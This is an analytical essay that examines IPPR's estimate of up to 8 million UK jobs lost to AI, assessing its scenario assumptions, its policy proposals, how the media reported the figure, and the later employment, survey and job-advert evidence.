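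That lower figure depends most on the assumption that firms turn only a quarter of the saved time into job cuts, which is weakly supported. The institute bases it partly on how firms reacted to falling demand in recessions. But a firm may keep staff through a recession because it expects customers to return, whereas the time saved by AI is a permanent change. The institute also cites other studies, including IPPR's report, but none of IPPR's scenarios has a share of a quarter. The central ones imply 36 per cent for here and now AI and 56 per cent for integrated AI.

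The delay before new work appears matters nearly as much. "Jet stream" and "whirlwind" have the same rapid rollout and productivity gains. But in "whirlwind", firms cut twice as many jobs and new work takes ten years to appear instead of three, so unemployment peaks five times as high. Gorsky found that, in past American data, new tasks raised demand for labour about a decade after productivity rose. The main scenario halves that delay on the grounds that technologies now spread faster.

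The assumption of a slow rollout has also become harder to defend. IPPR left out more advanced AI because it expected such systems to be decades away. Vickers reports in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?* that by late 2025 Jung thought agents that can carry out several steps of work had brought IPPR's second phase nearer than he had expected. A faster rollout would leave less time for new work to appear before old jobs disappeared.

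### Does policy choose the scenario?

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan argue that the better outcomes require a "job-centric industrial strategy". Its most distinctive proposal is ringfencing, in which government, employers and unions would agree on tasks that must involve a human even if AI helps, such as giving patients a diagnosis or teaching young children. The tax system would stop favouring automation over employment, and subsidies could reward firms that augment jobs. The government would support green jobs, which involve more manual work, and social jobs such as care and mental health nursing. It would also help people retrain, encourage shorter working hours and tax some of the gains from automation. They accept that green jobs would not be enough. They cite an estimate of up to 725,000 green jobs by 2030, about a sixth of the 4.4 million jobs lost in the central scenario.

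None of these policies appears in the scenario calculations. IPPR's press release presents the outcomes as depending on policy choices, but the scenarios differ only in whether customers buy more and, in the central case, in which jobs exceed 40 per cent exposure. A subsidy might change how firms behave, but the model doesn't estimate how much. It also doesn't test the claim that keeping more people in work can produce more output, because it counts extra output only where workers keep their jobs. The scenarios assume that someone can choose between augmentation and displacement, without showing that government can.

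Ringfencing would probably do little to reduce the 7.9 million. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan suggest protecting tasks that involve trust, moral judgement or high stakes, but the prompt's rules on empathy, authority and stakes already exclude many of these tasks from the total. Ringfencing them could prevent further losses in phase 3, but it would have to cover ordinary office work to lower the second-wave figure.

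The Tony Blair Institute opposes protecting professions from AI, calling it "economically damaging and likely futile", and would rather help people change jobs. IPPR largely agrees about helping people change jobs. Jung told Vickers that people who leave a job to retrain lose their whole income and, if they have no savings, must rely on benefits that are very low by international standards. The Tony Blair Institute proposes that workers and their employers pay into individual savings accounts, which workers could draw on while they retrain or look for work.

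## What has happened to the 8 million figure, and to exposed UK jobs, since 2024?

Jung and Srinivasa Desikan called full displacement an extreme case and wrote that their scenarios were "not predictions". In their summary, they rounded the 7.9 million job losses up to 8 million, the figure that spread.

IPPR headlined its press release "Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI unless government acts". The release listed all six results and quoted Jung as saying that a jobs apocalypse was not inevitable. But IPPR also wrote that the worst case was "a real possibility" without government action and with companies left to their own devices. No calculation in the full report supports that claim, because the scenarios do not model policy.

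News reports presented the 8 million figure differently. The Independent's *Up to eight million UK jobs at risk from AI, report says* kept the label "worst case scenario". In *AI ‘apocalypse’ could wipe out 8 million jobs in the U.K*, a Bloomberg story that Fortune also ran, Anghel (2024) wrote that without policy changes "researchers estimated AI will wipe out 8 million jobs", which presented an illustration as a forecast under existing policy. Workplace Insight described the jobs as "already at risk" in its headline, although IPPR's maximum for the tools of 2024 was 1.5 million.

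The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology told Bloomberg that the research was "hugely speculative" and that AI already contributed more than £3.7 billion a year to the economy. "Hugely speculative" is a fair description of the job totals, but AI's contribution to output does not show how many jobs it puts at risk. By January 2026 the UK government was citing exposure estimates itself, including an IMF estimate that about 70 per cent of British workers are in occupations with tasks AI could perform or enhance. The government added that researchers had not extensively tested such measures against real outcomes.

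### IPPR's later use of the figure

IPPR has continued to use the figure. In *Government's AI Action Plan is a first step* (January 2025), Jung gave both ends of the range: eight million job losses and no GDP gains, or no job losses and gains of up to £306 billion a year. This is more balanced than the 2024 headline, but it omits the central scenario, so two deliberately extreme cases look like the only possible outcomes.

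A month later, according to IPPR's *Revealed* (2025), AI could significantly transform or replace up to 70 per cent of tasks in "knowledge economy" jobs, such as project management and marketing. The figure comes from the earlier measurement of 22,000 tasks. It is higher than 59 per cent because it leaves out most manual and interpersonal work. It is close to the 2024 results for office tasks under integrated AI, though the press release does not mention that condition. The word "replace" also goes beyond what IPPR measured.

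In May 2026, announcing a report on workers' rights, IPPR (2026) wrote that it "estimates that up to eight million UK jobs could eventually be displaced". Eight million was the top of a range in the 2024 report, but the announcement presents it as an estimate with no lower figure beside it. "Eventually" is consistent with the 2024 scenarios, which had no dates, but it also means that no evidence from any particular year could count against the claim. Jung was more specific in the 2024 press release, where he said that generative AI could transform knowledge work "over the next five years", more than half of which have passed.

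### Employment in exposed occupations has grown

In *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?*, Serôdio looked for job losses in the Annual Population Survey, an official household survey, using data up to March 2026. This updated an analysis his think tank, British Progress, had published in April. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had grown by 5 to 10 per cent since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, depending on how he measured exposure. Employment in the least exposed occupations was 2 to 4 per cent below its 2021 level.

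These figures are hard to reconcile with mass displacement so far, but they do not show that AI created jobs. After the launch, an occupation more exposed than 90 per cent of the others grew between 1.7 and 6.1 per cent faster than one more exposed than only 10 per cent. Highly exposed occupations had also been growing faster before the launch, so Serôdio does not attribute the difference to AI. Given that earlier trend, exposed occupations might have grown even faster without AI, so the data cannot rule out some job losses.

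The comparison also depends on what happened to manual work. Almost all of the fall in the least exposed group was in building trades, machine operation, warehousing and delivery, while care work and waiting tables grew. Serôdio blames planning restrictions and high costs, noting that brick deliveries have fallen by about 30 per cent since 2018. A decline in construction makes office work look healthier by comparison, regardless of how AI affects office jobs.

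Programming is a useful case because AI has changed it so much. The number of programmers peaked just after ChatGPT's launch and then fell, but full-time employment rose by 18,000 in the latest year. The total is still below the peak, though above the 2004 to 2019 trend. Since early 2021, cyber security jobs have roughly tripled and the number of web designers has fallen. Serôdio thinks employers are giving software work different job titles more than they are cutting it.

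This evidence mainly concerns IPPR's second wave. Serôdio's examples of highly exposed workers are coders, analysts and brokers, whereas IPPR's first wave begins with secretaries and human resources administrators. Growth among analysts could easily hide a fall among secretaries.

The direct test would be to count secretaries, administrators and customer service staff in each year since 2022 and compare the numbers with the earlier trend, because word processors and email were reducing secretarial work long before ChatGPT. The Annual Population Survey records occupations, so the comparison is possible, but Serôdio does not report these groups separately, and the government's January 2026 assessment has no figures for them. Without such figures, one cannot check IPPR's most specific warning, that existing tools could displace about a third of administrative jobs.

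### Employers and workers give very different accounts

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The average British answer was a 0.14 per cent fall in employment, according to Serôdio's *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*. Across 33 million workers, that would be about 46,000 jobs, less than a tenth of the 545,000 in IPPR's central scenario for existing tools.

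The survey of workers that IPPR publicised in May 2026 suggests far more. One in 25 said they had already lost a job because of AI, and one in five said it was making their job worse.

One in 25 of the whole workforce would be 1.3 million people. At the recent average of 450,000 redundancies a year, Britain would have had about 1.6 million from all causes between ChatGPT's launch and May 2026, so AI would have to have caused most of them. Freelancers who lose clients do not count as redundant, which makes the workers' figure slightly more plausible. But workers often cannot know why an employer cut their job, and IPPR's press release does not give the sample size. The executives may prefer not to admit to cuts. The true number is probably closer to the executives' answer, because losses as large as the workers' answers imply should be visible in the employment data.

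### Job adverts fell most for well-paid work

Employers can stop hiring without dismissing anyone, so a fall in demand should show up in job adverts before employment. Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London found such a fall in a 2025 study of British job postings. According to the UK government's summary, postings were 3.9 per cent lower when exposure was one standard deviation higher. An occupation one standard deviation above average is more exposed than roughly five in six others. The difference became statistically significant about seven months after ChatGPT's release and then grew. After about 20 months, postings were back at their original level.

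The fall was almost entirely in high-salary occupations, with no significant change in low-salary ones. This is hard to reconcile with IPPR's finding that existing tools affect very few high-paid jobs. Perhaps employers save more by leaving a well-paid post empty, even if AI helps less with the work. The cause may instead be in the technology industry. Vickers reports that adverts fell most sharply for technical roles such as software engineers and data analysts, and rose slightly for customer-facing roles such as sales representatives.

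The recovery counts against the idea that AI caused the fall. AI tools were improving and more firms were adopting them, so any effect of AI should have kept growing.

Klein Teeselink also compared firms and found that those with highly exposed workforces cut employment by 4.5 per cent on average and junior posts by 5.8 per cent, and became 16.3 percentage points less likely to advertise new vacancies. These cuts are compatible with the growth Serôdio found, because an occupation can grow nationally while the most exposed firms employ fewer people.

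McKinsey's figures show a larger gap in job adverts, which fell by 38 per cent for highly exposed occupations and by 21 per cent for less exposed ones between 2022 and 2025. But something other than AI presumably caused most of the 21 per cent fall, and it may have reduced adverts for highly exposed occupations more.

The government's assessment gives two reasons for caution about all such comparisons. The first is that "exposure is not adoption", so an occupation can score highly even if few of its employers use AI. The second is that exposed occupations differ from the rest in ways unrelated to AI. The assessment cites American researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, who argue that rising interest rates may better explain the fall in hiring. Rates began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and weighed heavily on finance, information and professional services, where exposure is also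 high.

### Why are fewer young people in work?

The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) found that the share of 16- to 24-year-olds in payrolled employment fell from 54.9 to 50.6 per cent between December 2022 and December 2025. This fall of 4.3 percentage points is equivalent to 330,000 people. It is smaller than the falls in the pandemic (6.5 points) and the 2008 financial crisis (5.4 points).

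The newest figures show little recovery. Business Quarter's *Youth employment challenges persist despite quarterly improvement* (2026) reports that 959,000 people aged 16 to 24, or 12.7 per cent, were not in education, employment or training in July to September 2026. That was 22,000 fewer than in the previous quarter but 17,000 more than a year earlier. Morning Star's *‘Go further,’ unions tell Burnham after data shows rise in youth unemployment* (2026) puts youth unemployment at 16.4 per cent in the three months to May, the highest for 11 years, compared with 4.9 per cent for all ages. Older workers have not had the same trouble. Vigar (2026), in *Labour Market Briefing*, reports that the overall employment rate rose slightly over the year to 75.4 per cent.

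The fall began just after ChatGPT's launch, which makes AI an obvious possible cause. The IFS doubts that an ordinary downturn explains the whole fall, partly because the regions where young people fared worse were not consistently those where older adults did. It names AI and worsening mental health as possible causes, and says it is unclear from the data how much increases in the minimum wage for young people contributed.

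Most of the details suggest a cause other than AI. The largest fall, 7.3 percentage points, was among 16- and 17-year-olds, who mostly do casual work alongside their studies. Serôdio finds the steepest losses for under-25s in transport, retail, hospitality and communications. He describes these as the least exposed sectors, which is reasonable for the first three but doubtful for communications. Vigar adds that retail and hospitality, where many people find their first job, lost 140,000 jobs in the past year.

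Two findings point the other way. Employment among 22- to 24-year-olds, most of whom have finished studying, fell by 4.8 points. The number of 16- to 24-year-olds working in computer programming fell by 44 per cent in 2024, though the UK government warns against attributing this fall to AI.

Even where entry-level office jobs have declined, home working is a rival explanation to AI. In *The Broken Ladder*, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of the London School of Economics studied hiring in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia. As Serôdio reports, the junior share of new hires in these countries has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. When the researchers analysed the two factors separately, each standard-deviation increase in exposure to AI or suitability for home working was associated with a fall of 1.4 to 1.9 points in the junior share. When they included both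 factors together, the effect of home working hardly changed, while the effect of AI became indistinguishable from zero.

The proposed explanation is that juniors learn more slowly at home and take up more of their seniors' time, so firms gain less from hiring them. Occupations with high AI exposure also tend to score highly for home working, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Still, the result weakens IPPR's argument that firms are hiring fewer beginners because AI can do their work. The study measures hiring only up to 2025, so it does not rule out a growing effect of AI from now on.

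### How far has the second wave arrived?

The technology for IPPR's second wave now exists. Agents can do what IPPR assumed integrated AI would do, and they run on much stronger models than GPT-4. The UK government reported in January 2026 that the length and complexity of the coding, cybersecurity and research tasks agents could complete on their own had been doubling about every seven months. It also cited a test on more than 1,300 professional tasks, which took experts seven hours on average. Reviewers rated the best model's work as good as or better than the experts' in nearly half of cases. The tasks were precisely specified and self-contained, unlike much office work, but models have improved since the test.

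Jung told Vickers that the occupations his report identified as exposed were probably still the right ones. But 59 per cent may now be too low an estimate of what AI could speed up.

Adoption is further behind. The latest official survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), is based on telephone interviews with 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. It found that 32 per cent used AI, up from 16 per cent a year earlier, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026). Despite this fast growth, about two-thirds of businesses still did not use AI, whereas all of IPPR's scenarios assume that firms use it wherever it can help.

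Adoption rates from different surveys are hard to compare. Jung and Srinivasa Desikan cited a government estimate that 68 per cent of large firms had adopted AI by 2020, while the Office for National Statistics found 36 per cent in mid-2025. The surveys must have counted different things as AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69 per cent of firms in the four countries they studied used it. The doubling from 16 to 32 per cent is more informative because both figures come from the same survey series.

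A firm also counts as an AI user whether its staff occasionally consult a chatbot or its AI agents process every invoice, but only the second use resembles IPPR's integrated AI. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected larger effects in the next three years, including a 0.7 per cent cut in employment at their firms. A cut of that size across the whole British workforce would be about 230,000 jobs, roughly a twentieth of the 4.4 million in IPPR's central scenario for integrated AI. Employees in the same countries expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 per cent.
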